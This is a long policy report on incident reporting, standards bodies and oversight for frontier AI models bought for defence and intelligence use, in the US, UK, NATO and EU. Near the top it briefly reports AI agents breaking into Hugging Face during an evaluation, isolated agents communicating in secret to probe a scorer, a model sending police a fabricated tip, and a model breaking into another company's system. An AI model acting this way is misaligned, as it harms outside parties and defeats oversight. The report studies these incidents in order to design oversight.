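The practices followed several incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during a cyber evaluation. METR's August investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

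Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found four days later, on 20 July, that its agents were probably responsible. A 72-hour rule would have required OpenAI to report to the government by 23 July, ten days after the attack ended.

Notifying Australia took much longer. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* lists the Medicare portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, among the affected systems, and reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. The Banks and Gillibrand bill sets a three-day limit for reporting serious incidents, but the limit runs from discovery, so a company that took 81 days to notice a breach could report it on day 84 and still comply. The bill also concerns reports to the Pentagon, and would not by itself entitle Australia to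 be notified.

Other companies were also slow to detect or confirm incidents. Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent Philadelphia police a fabricated tip on 18 July and that this went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a May breach by Gemini. In another case, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner left test machines connected to the live internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation.

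An executive at the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. About half involved actions that reached an outside party. His own tally is more than 80, though he sells security services and the difference may partly reflect how he counts. Voluntary disclosure has produced useful information, including a good deal that embarrassed the companies. Its main failing is that victims depended on the developer to notice the problem and tell them promptly. The October practices ask developers to notify affected parties but set no fixed deadline.

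### Should reporting be compulsory?

Compulsory reporting is hardest on small firms. S. 5601 mostly avoids this by exempting them, but CMMC will probably apply to the whole defence industry, and Bynum's amendment has no obvious exemption for small suppliers. Mitch and colleagues recommend requirements proportionate to a company's risk and capacity, and warn that strict rules tied to federal contracts could deter developers from selling to the government. A small firm with a sensitive model could reasonably be required to report incidents but not to certify its whole security programme every 90 days.

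Large developers may instead have to report the same incident to several agencies. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require certain developers to report to the Commerce Department, S. 5601 would require reports to the Pentagon, and other rules already require some cyber incidents to be reported to CISA. If all three agencies accepted the same form, security staff would save time when they are busiest.

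Developers could also report too much. If agents triggered flags as often as GPT-6 Astra did in OpenAI's internal tasks, a company that ran a million tasks a day would have about 630 flags to review, and most might be trivial. The slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguish formal notices to an authority from the continuous exchange of safety knowledge. A rule could follow the same division. Reporting should be compulsory for theft of weights and for agents that reach government data or outside systems, because these incidents are serious and fairly rare. Near-misses are more common and harder to define, and companies will probably describe them more frankly if reporting is voluntary.

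The reports would attract spies. If a foreign intelligence service learned who can access each developer's weights and which vulnerabilities remain open, it would know whom to recruit and where to attack. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by leaving the most sensitive details with each company and sending cleared inspectors to read them there. This would cost more and make companies harder to compare, but otherwise a single leak could compromise every major supplier.

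Liability gives companies a reason to write less down. National Law Review advises them to conduct some investigations under a lawyer's direction, so that the findings may stay out of court. It also expects the voluntary practices to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, which could expose firms that ignored them to liability. A House bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, would reduce the fear of investigations by creating a board with no enforcement powers to study major cyber incidents. The board's findings would not make anyone civilly or criminally liable, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

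CSET notes that developers already worry about their reputations, and the Anthropic dispute gives them another reason to conceal problems. The D.C. Circuit does not require a bad motive, so an honest report that a model had disobeyed its instructions could become evidence for excluding the company. Several reports might look like the "pattern of conduct" for which NSPM-11 requires termination. Congress could protect developers that report openly by barring the department from using a prompt and truthful report as the only ground for exclusion or termination.

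Even if reporting is compulsory, a developer might hide a theft, and the department may then be able to learn of it only from an engineer who was there. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect AI companies' employees and contractors from retaliation if they report security vulnerabilities. He tried to speed its passage in late September, but it was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

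## Which institution should write and enforce the standard?

Some institution would have to receive these reports, act when a company failed to send one, write the test methods, decide which updates need approval and remove suppliers that break the rules. Mitch and colleagues' RAND study describes four ways of organising such work, based on a comparison of existing American security regimes. The study covers theft, misuse and tampering, so its conclusions fit the security part of a defence standard better than the parts on refusals and permitted uses.

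### A regulator with its own statute

Under the strictest option, Congress would pass a law covering every developer of high-risk models, including those that sell nothing to the government. The regulator would be a rebuilt CAISI (the testing centre now called CAISSI), led by a five-member board that the president appoints and the Senate confirms. Developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train would face the strictest security requirements and regular mock attacks by government testers. For a critical violation, Mitch and colleagues suggest a fine of $10 million plus, for instance, $5 million for every day the violation continues, with a cap of perhaps 2% of annual revenue.

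For Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was $47 billion in May, the fine would take about six months to reach the cap of $940 million. A company with revenue of $50 million would pay at most $1 million, however dangerous its model. Training computation is also a poor guide to military risk. A small model that ranks targets might fall into the lowest tier, where developers certify their own compliance.

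Nuclear power is the strongest precedent, because nobody may run a reactor without a licence and the regulator can suspend or revoke it. The scheme for high-risk chemical sites has a weaker record. It set 18 security objectives and let each site choose how to meet them, which suited sites as different as factories and university laboratories. But officials went more than a decade without updating the cybersecurity guidance, and Congress let the scheme's legal authority expire in 2023. The health privacy law HIPAA is still in force, but its enforcers lost 30% of their investigators between 2010 and 2023 while breaches and complaints rose.

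The present administration is unlikely to support such a regulator. Its March 2026 AI framework rules out a new federal agency to regulate the technology, according to *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul. Rebuilding CAISSI would technically avoid a new agency, but it would still create the kind of regulator the framework opposes.

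### Approval as a condition of sale

The government could instead refuse to buy from developers that lack adequate security. OMB would issue the policy, and procurement officials would write it into contracts. A new branch of FedRAMP, which approves cloud services, would authorise developers under the study's three-tier scheme. This needs no new law. The small targeting model would be subject to strict requirements because its work is sensitive. A developer that fell short would lose its authorisation, but one that found the rules too burdensome could stop selling to the government.

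FedRAMP's office was too small, and it took so long to approve new cloud providers that some agencies used uncertified services. The Defense Department used to let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. A 2019 audit of a sample found that some lacked basics such as multifactor authentication, and the department now requires many contractors to pass an outside assessment.

The programme for contractors that handle classified information relies on detailed instructions. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that these were easier to follow than flexible rules, though other interviewees found the instructions too rigid. Detailed instructions would suit the storage of model weights, where the right locks and access controls are fairly well understood, but would suit the testing of agents much less, because nobody yet knows the right procedure.

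### A consortium or a promise

Developers could also govern themselves through a consortium that writes standards, arranges audits and publishes a list of certified members. The electricity industry tried this after a 1965 blackout cut power to more than 30 million people. Its council, NERC, set voluntary standards, but some utilities did not fully follow them. After a larger blackout in 2003, Congress gave the standards legal force in 2005. Industry still drafts them, but federal regulators approve and enforce them.

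The payment card industry writes and enforces its own security standard. The rules can be specific because shops, banks and processors handle similar data, but a company may use a different method if it can show that it achieves the same result. However, researchers found that some scanners used for certification missed known vulnerabilities, so insecure companies could be certified.

Mitch and colleagues conclude from the electricity and card cases that industry schemes still depend on government power. That is right about electricity but less convincing about cards, since their comparison traces the card rules to an industry council, not a statute. Card companies have power of their own because shops must accept their terms to take cards. A consortium of AI developers controls nothing that its members need as badly. The Defense Department could give members a reason to comply by buying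 only from those that are certified.

In the loosest of the four models, each developer keeps its own rules and the government helps. Officials could warn a company that a foreign intelligence service was targeting it, lend it security testers or vet its staff. This help would be valuable under the other three models too, but it has a poor record as a substitute for a standard. HIPAA's enforcers relied mainly on self-assessment in the early years and found widespread failures once they began auditing a sample.

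Mitch and colleagues rate their models by the security achieved, the likelihood of compliance and the burden on industry. They rate a statutory regulator best on security and compliance, and worst on burden. The table shows how the same models rate on five qualities that matter to a defence buyer.

| Model | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Coverage | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
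| Statutory regulator | Slow: needs a law, then regulations | Must hire it or borrow government testers | High if the board and budget are secure | Every high-risk developer | Fines, suspension of training or release, publicity |
| Approval for federal use | Moderate: needs a policy and a contract clause | Moderate, with outside assessors | Moderate, because the customer also wants the product | Developers that sell to the government | Loss of approval |
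| Industry consortium | Fairly fast once members agree | High | Low | Members only | Loss of certification, publicity |
| Self-regulation with government help | Fastest | High inside companies, uneven elsewhere | Lowest | Whoever volunteers | None |

The RAND study has better evidence on compliance than on security outcomes. There is little public data on how secure the regulated companies were, so the study could not determine which regulatory model protects best. Relatively few of its 17 interviews were with current employees of AI companies.

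### The candidates in Washington

CNSS has the clearest authority over classified work. Its rules bind agencies and apply to developers only through contracts and authorizations, so it fits the model of approval for federal use. It could not write a standard for every defence use, because routine administrative systems are largely outside its remit.

The NSA, whose director is National Manager for national security systems, has the technical skill to write and enforce a standard, and it tests defence contractors' security free of charge. But it also wants to use the models, and the Federation of American Scientists objects to its double role in the government's voluntary cyber review. The same objection would apply to a defence standard, and the agency could lose a tool such as Mythos if it gave the model a failing grade.

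The Defense Department's AI office could act sooner than any other candidate by putting terms into its next contract. It also fits the federal-use model, but it has too few staff and answers to Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the case for excluding it. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) describes a much wider role that the administration considered for the department in May, in which the Pentagon would safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments. This would have covered civilian tools, such as chatbots that answer questions about parking permits. Trump's June executive order created a voluntary review instead.

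The Director of National Intelligence could extend a federal-use standard to the CIA, which the Defense Department's rules do not bind. The Director coordinates 18 intelligence organisations, but nine of them belong to the Defense Department, and the Director would need the Defense Secretary's cooperation to apply the standard to those nine.

CAISSI is formally the most independent candidate, since it belongs to the Commerce Department and buys no weapons or intelligence tools. It already tests models from five developers, and RAND proposes making it the statutory regulator. But it is struggling. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

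Two former officials told reporters that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials will soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others hope that closeness to the president will bring the centre more money and attention. That could happen, but a tester that depends on a president's favour will find it hard to fail a model he wants to use.

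The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that promotes safety research and shared technical practices, is the closest existing body to a consortium. Mitch and colleagues see it as a possible foundation but think no existing body is large enough. By 2024 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, NVIDIA, Reflection and Oracle, four of the eight companies that signed classified-network agreements in May, were not on that list, so the Forum could not have bound them.

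### What companies and legislators told the White House

Over the summer, the White House and several developers worked out a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026) reports that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI reviewed a draft. SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) reports that officials also met companies including Meta and Nvidia on 4 August and had no plans to publish the details.

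The companies were concerned with contracts as well as safety. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that large technology companies were proposing ways to keep receiving federal contracts. According to ABC News, OpenAI asked policymakers for more money and support for CAISI. OpenAI had an interest in this because a well-staffed centre could finish its reviews sooner, but a start-up would benefit too.

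In September Anthropic went further and promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and OpenAI made the same commitment. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Their access would still be useful to a defence buyer if the contract let them report directly to the government.

Two leaked terms of the framework also suited the companies. Coleman reports that it excluded open models and encouraged developers to share other models as close to public release as possible. Late sharing means the government holds a valuable secret for less time, but leaves testers little time to find a fault. Excluding open models makes little sense for defence, because the department approved suppliers of open models for its classified networks in May.

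Legislators objected mainly to the secrecy and unpredictability of the process. On 3 August, five Democratic senators called the government's approach to restricting access "ad hoc and unpredictable", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. They warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could cut off American ones, and asked for a public framework set by statute. This warning is a prediction, but customers had lost access to two American models only weeks earlier.

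Representative Josh Gottheimer complained in July of "far too much confusion" in the White House's vetting, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). KQ2, a Missouri television station, also reported that people inside AI companies did not know which types of model the government would review.

The administration's defenders think fixed rules would soon become outdated. One of them told Cybersecurity Dive that officials did not want "the bureaucrats to define this space" when even experts cannot tell where AI is heading. That is a fair objection to permanent technical thresholds, but not to publishing who makes a decision, how long it takes and how a company can challenge it. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

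Several House members preferred legislation. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let federal authorities halt a model. Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that, after the Hugging Face attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to amend another bill, the FRONTIER Act, to cover AI containment. The audit bill comes closest to a shared standard, since accredited auditors would need common criteria.

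### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed an accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The Israeli outlet ynet reports in *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ* that each company would introduce four layers of control and audit. The accord calls for strong internal controls to monitor what models can do and how well they follow their intended goals. It also covers an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

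The accord counts as self-regulation in RAND's scheme because it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". By early November his administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News. An external auditor could make the promises more credible, but only if somebody specified what the auditor must check and published at least some of the findings.

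Coverage is also a problem, because four of the eight companies with classified-network agreements did not sign (Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection). Anthropic signed four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the company's exclusion from defence contracts, so the government was treating it as both a supply chain risk and a partner in safety.

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar*, 2026). The White House has since announced that Trump has formally established the Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI risks. As ABC News describes it, the announcement gave no details of the Force's powers over contracts or tests.

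Clayton's two posts could help, because the Director of National Intelligence already shares responsibility for the test methods and security practices that NSPM-11 ordered. He could press the agencies to agree on a single set of methods and practices. But he also represents intelligence agencies that want access to the models, and the president can dismiss him at will.

### Split authority

The Defense Secretary controls military contracts, the Committee on National Security Systems sets policy for national security systems, the Director of National Intelligence shares responsibility for intelligence work, and the General Services Administration has its own clause for civilian purchases. None of them can now write one rule for all defence and intelligence use. If two of them defined a material update to a model differently, a developer could satisfy one agency and breach its contract with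 another.

The Commerce Department can disrupt the supply of a model without being part of any of these arrangements. On 12 June it ordered Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from every foreign national, even those inside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers, and Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute*. An agency that depended on the developer's own service would have needed a backup for those 18 days, though a copy on an isolated government network could have kept running.

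Congress could settle the question by naming a lead body and requiring the others to accept its test results. The Congressional Research Service report that MeriTalk summarises also lists closer oversight and waiting for the courts as options. Waiting would do little to produce a common standard, because the Anthropic cases concern the government's power to exclude a company, not how it should test a company's models.

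### Clearances and slow rules

Anthropic waited 18 months for its Top Secret facility clearance. If a start-up had applied on the day GPT-6 Astra came out and waited as long, it would receive its clearance in March 2028. If the standard is classified, the start-up could not read the requirements until then. Mitch and colleagues report that many firms with fewer than 50 employees already see the requirements for classified work and defence cybersecurity as serious barriers to government contracts.

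Officials could avoid much of this difficulty by publishing the test method, the definitions and the pass mark, and classifying only the test items and the results for sensitive missions. A developer would then know, for example, that its model must summarise intercepts with fewer than one serious error per 1,000 intercepts, without seeing a real one. Even test items that contain no secrets should stay unpublished, because developers could train their models on the answers.

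Rulemaking is even slower. The audit that exposed weak contractor cybersecurity appeared in July 2019, but the department did not publish the final rule for its certification programme until October 2024. OpenAI replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra after 75 days. At that rate, a developer could release about 25 versions while officials finished one rule. Few developers will keep up that rate for years, but a standard tied to the features of current models would still be obsolete before it took effect.

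A durable rule would require a current test and leave its content to a technical body that can revise it every few months. The payment card standard also usefully allows alternative methods. Under a similar provision, a developer with a better way of containing agents could use it at once if an assessor agreed that it met the same objective. The assessor would need expertise that the government is short of.

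### Scarce expertise

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. A single agency could need about 44 full-time experts to keep two suppliers' models tested. If each expert cost $200,000 a year, the total would be nearly $9 million, almost CAISSI's whole budget.

The small number of companies is a point in the government's favour. Perhaps a dozen train models that a defence standard would need to cover, so a few dozen good testers could know each company well. That is impossible in health care, where HIPAA's enforcement office, at its lowest staffing, had 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 17,000.

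Hiring outside testers would ease the shortage, but agencies would still need skilled officials. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that a testing company's misconfiguration gave Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 unintended internet access during a cybersecurity evaluation, and that the model then broke into another company's system. An agency that buys such tests needs someone who can spot an unsafe set-up before the test begins.

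### Large suppliers and competition law

The developers with the most expertise also have the most to gain from shaping the rules. According to AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, only companies taking part in the White House review could see its framework. Fortune reported that smaller developers were unhappy about this. A large supplier could ask for requirements that it already meets and that a new competitor could not afford to meet. Such requirements might be good for security, so officials cannot reject them merely because of who proposed them.

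Open drafting would reduce the danger. The card industry's council has an advisory board of banks, merchants and processors. A defence equivalent could include small developers, integrators, military users and researchers who do no work for suppliers. It could also publish its unclassified drafts. Officials should have to explain why each costly requirement is necessary.

Competition law limits what companies can agree on without government involvement. Rivals that settle on a method for counting errors are unlikely to harm customers. If they agree to refuse sales of models for surveillance, or to delay their releases by six months, a court might find an illegal restraint of trade even if their motives were good. A 2004 law limits the damages that standards bodies face when they notify the government of their work, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

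A more promising route is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, under government supervision. Companies that carry out an approved agreement get a defence against antitrust claims. Developers could use section 708 to agree on notice periods or share evidence about attacks, but it is much less suitable for deciding what surveillance the public must accept.

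### Retaliation and changes of president

A developer that helps write a standard may have to tell its largest customer that a planned use is unsafe, as Anthropic did about autonomous weapons. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that the 17 former officials who support Anthropic's appeal warn that the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets any administration "punish any company that falls out of favor". They also fear that the ruling will affect how other developers negotiate.

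It is hard to tell how much companies are holding back. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI* suggests that the treatment of Anthropic helps explain why others signed testing agreements. But Anthropic has such an agreement too, and the others may have signed because they think government testing is useful. A standards body could lower the risk of speaking up by recording technical objections without company names. There are so few developers that officials might still guess who objected, so any law that protects honest incident reports should cover these objections too.

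A new president may cancel whatever the developers and officials agree on. NSM-25 lasted less than twenty months. CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also changed with the administration. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the renegotiated versions reflect Trump's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary's directives.

But some presidential directives last. The one that created the National Manager's role dated from 1990, and presidents of both parties left it in place for 36 years, probably because few voters or companies objected to it. A statute offers more protection, although Congress can let one lapse, as it did with the chemical security law. A standard would have a better chance of surviving if its test methods were separate from disputed limits on surveillance or weapons, because a new president could then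 change the limits without discarding the tests.

### Dividing the work

The most useful precedent is the electricity sector, where industry drafts the technical standards and the government approves and enforces them. For frontier models, CAISSI could bring developers, agencies and outside researchers together to write the test methods. CNSS could adopt those methods for national security systems, and the Defense Department could write them into contracts for its other systems. Assessors who work for neither the developer nor the purchasing office would run the tests.

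This arrangement combines the developers' expertise with the government's power to refuse a purchase. An agency could reject a model without controlling the test. The main weakness is that industry drafters may set the standard too low, as auditors found when electricity's cybersecurity standards left out parts of recognised best practice. CAISI also could not do this work with its present budget and leadership. Until Congress strengthens CAISI, CNSS could start with classified systems and borrow testers from the NSA, provided someone outside the NSA makes the final decision.

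### Checking a standard that outsiders cannot read

Some of the standard will be secret no matter who writes it. NSPM-11 has a classified annex, and an agency cannot publish the exact conditions under which its targeting software fails. People outside the chain of command would still need to know whether the agency ran the tests and whether it ignored the results.

Inspectors general are well placed to investigate because they work inside agencies and can hold clearances. The Defense Department's inspector general carried out the 2019 audit that exposed false assurance about contractors' cybersecurity. In 2024, the health department's inspector general found that HIPAA audits were too narrow to judge how well organisations protected electronic records. But the Defense Secretary can block an audit on certain national security grounds. The inspector general must then tell Congress. In January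 2025, President Trump dismissed the Defense Department's inspector general and more than a dozen others, so inspectors general have reason to worry about losing their jobs.

Congressional committees have stronger powers, including subpoenas and control of funding, and their members can read classified annexes. The five senators asked for an unclassified answer with a secret supplement if necessary, and a committee could ask every agency for the same each year. The committee would need technical staff to understand the answers, and it could not rely on prompt cooperation from an administration that has refused to follow some of Congress's directions.

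Assessors with security clearances could examine the tests themselves. The Federation of American Scientists names MITRE's security engineering centre and the Institute for Defense Analyses among the federally funded centres that could do this. Outside audits also have some bipartisan support. Tom's Hardware's *White House considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden adviser, jointly called on Congress to require audits of developers' safety claims. Buchanan also advises Anthropic, so his support is not entirely disinterested. For a defence standard, the assessor should send its findings to the inspector general and the committees as well as to the agency. Otherwise, an official could hide a bad result.

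Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every important decision about an AI system be recorded before anyone acts on it. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary stating who made the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. Officials could classify the record's content but not its existence, and would have to give a reason and a time limit for anything they withheld. The names of people who objected would stay with the supervisor, which would make it safer for a junior analyst to speak up.

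For the analyst's summariser, the public entry might name the official who approved a particular version on 3 March for use on intercepted messages. It could add that testers raised two objections, one of which led to stricter conditions of use, and that the error rates would remain secret for three years. A reader could not judge the model from such entries, but a journalist or senator could use them to ask why nobody had objected to any of the last 40 approvals, or why an agency had approved a new version without recording a test.

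The proposal is conceptual and covers AI developers and users in general, so it needs changes for intelligence work. The law lets the NSA withhold its employees' names, and even the existence of some programmes is classified. In those cases, the agency could give the committees a complete list of decisions and publish only the total number of approvals, challenges and reversals. The public would then have very little information about the most sensitive uses and would have to rely on the committees to notice a missing test and object to it.

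## How do allied governments handle the same problem?

The British Ministry of Defence has one published directive for nearly all its AI, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936. It requires someone to be accountable for each use of a system. The directive applies to targeting software and a language model in a personnel office, but not to search engines or low-risk office tools. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a new version is due about now, but the November 2024 version still seems to be in force.

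### Who answers for a British system

Each of the ministry's main organisations must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure its AI projects are properly assured. Every major organisation had done so by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MoD publishes report on responsible military AI*. Each organisation's board also sends the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, an annual statement of ethical assurance backed by auditable evidence.

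The riskier a project is, the more senior the official who must approve it. Organisations can approve projects rated "minor" or "moderate" themselves. A "major" project needs approval from a defence-wide body, and a "severe" or "critical" one needs approval from the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, a minister. The rating depends on the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. A tool that summarises intercepted messages might therefore be "major" on its own but "moderate" if analysts check every summary against the originals. If the analysts stop checking, the risk goes back up to "major", but the defence-wide body will not have approved the project.

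The directive does not list forbidden systems. The ministry's view is that compliance depends on how a system works, and that few ideas are impossible to carry out responsibly. The directive does require "meaningful human control", and officials must take a system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds.

### The evidence a project must produce

The summariser's team would first have to define its operating conditions, such as the languages and message lengths it should handle. The team would then have to show that the tool works across those conditions, including at their limits, and behaves safely outside them. After each update, the team would have to test old behaviour as well as new. Every summary would have to state that AI helped to produce it.

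The directive acknowledges that nobody may be able to explain why a model reached a particular answer, so it relies heavily on testing, but it sets no pass marks. Performance must reach "a level of confidence that is commensurate with the risk", which leaves each team to decide whether 300 clean trials are enough or 3,000 are needed. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that the ministry's Defence AI Centre publish minimum thresholds for each risk level.

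The Centre has produced a handbook with templates for the paperwork. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* explains that a model card records what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails, while a system card covers the whole system around it. The handbook's legal and ethical part was unfinished when Whittaker wrote. The Centre also runs the AI Model Arena, where suppliers can test their models on defence tasks. It opened in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The Arena is closer to what an analyst needs than the American pre-release tests, because it tests models in realistic missions and under attack. CSIS describes the Arena as a pilot without permanent funding, and says there is no defined way to use its results in monitoring models once they are in service.

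### Models from outside suppliers

A purchased model must meet the same standard of confidence as one the ministry built. If the purchased model is foreign, the senior officer must also be satisfied that it meets British policy.

It is almost impossible for a frontier model to meet the ministry's requirement that the origin of all training data "must be assured and documented", because developers train on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web. The directive lets teams adapt requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. Any team buying a commercial frontier model would probably need that exception.

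The directive is weaker on contracts. Officials "should" consider access to models and data and assess whether foreign export controls could stop the ministry from operating or upgrading a system, but the directive defines "should" as recommended, not compulsory. CSIS points out that the ministry's standard contract conditions were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not cover model weights. CSIS proposes clauses on escrow, notice of changes and exit, and would require suppliers to disclose which underlying models they use and the countries where the computing takes place.

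British policy does not settle who decides on permitted uses when a supplier has its own limits. Hogan Lovells illustrates the problem with a fictional tool, Raven Assist, whose supplier forbids its use to select or guide lethal force. A contractor feeds the tool's output into another system, and it becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The ministry says a human made the decision, while the supplier says its ban was meant to prevent this kind of use. Both have a reasonable case, and procurement law often limits how much they can change the contract after it is awarded. A disagreement like this could easily become a British version of the Anthropic dispute.

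The Ministry of Defence is also starting to favour British control when it buys AI. In July 2026 it gave notice, in *Programme Frontier*, of a programme worth about £100 million to bring frontier AI into defence, beginning with tools to protect military networks. Under the draft criteria, services hosted or controlled abroad may score lower, and bidders that depend on them should offer a plan for moving to British control. A preference is more realistic than a ban because the leading models come from American and Chinese companies.

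### The AI Security Institute and OpenAI's memorandum

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of Britain's technology department (DSIT), not the Ministry of Defence. It got its current name in February 2025, when the government gave it a stronger focus on security and said it would work with the ministry's research laboratory and the wider national security community. AISI can use its tests to warn defence users about what a model might do, as it did with GPT-6 Astra, but under JSP 936 the ministry still decides whether to approve a model for military use.

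The British government has an agreement with OpenAI that mentions defence. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) lists "defence and security" among the areas where the two might develop "sovereign solutions". It also says they may set up a programme to share technical information, building on OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI. The memorandum is voluntary, has no legal force and does not affect later procurement decisions. It contains no terms on permitted uses, updates or withdrawal, so a British commander could not rely on it if OpenAI changed a model. It is unclear whether the Ministry of Defence signed a more specific agreement with any frontier developer in 2026.

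### NATO's principles and the purchase of Maven

NATO members agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO's AI strategy is meant to put these principles into practice while speeding up adoption and making members' systems work together.

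Governments can't use a principle such as reliability to exclude a bad product unless they have a test of whether products meet it. NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was supposed to provide such a test through a certification standard for responsible AI. The board began work in February 2023 and hoped to finish that year, but in November 2024 the British directive still described the standard as under development.

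Four months later NATO bought the Maven Smart System from Palantir. According to DefenseScoop's *NATO inks deal with Palantir for Maven AI system*, the purchase took six months from setting out the requirement, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reported that the alliance's operational headquarters would start using the system within 30 days. NATO did not disclose the contract's value.

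It is unclear what Palantir had to do under the principles. If the certification standard was still unfinished, as the British directive suggests, NATO could not have made a certificate a condition of purchase. It may have set other conditions in the contract, or checked the software against the principles less formally. This matters because Maven is used for warfighting. The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), which runs NATO exercises, calls it the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for that purpose, and it uses large language models. After NATO had installed Maven at two headquarters, a British vice-admiral told Janes, "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". He wanted AI to support decisions under clear constraints, which would have been easier to set before NATO bought the system.

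### What the European Union leaves out

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 is the most detailed AI law of any ally, but Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever carries out the work. The exemption therefore covers a company that runs a summariser for French military intelligence as well as the agency itself. If a police force borrows the tool for an ordinary criminal investigation, the Act applies to that use.

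The exclusion leaves member states to decide which military uses to allow, what to test and how far to trust foreign suppliers. Their use of exempt systems is still bound by the law of armed conflict, their constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights, but two neighbouring armies could buy the same model under very different rules.

A developer that sells its model to the public in Europe still has duties under the EU AI Act, such as documenting the model and, if it is among the most capable, assessing serious risks. A defence ministry that buys the same model benefits from that work. It is less clear whether these duties apply to a model made only for defence, because the Act's defence exclusion refers to AI systems, and the Act regulates general-purpose models separately.

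Member states could still agree on defence rules outside the Act. CSIS cites a 2025 finding by the European Defence Agency that military AI needs updates too often to go through a full qualification process each time. A shared method for quick retests would save each member state from developing its own.

### Eighteen days without two models

Countries that buy American models depend on the American government as well as the company that sells them. That government can act suddenly, as it did with the export controls of 12 June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

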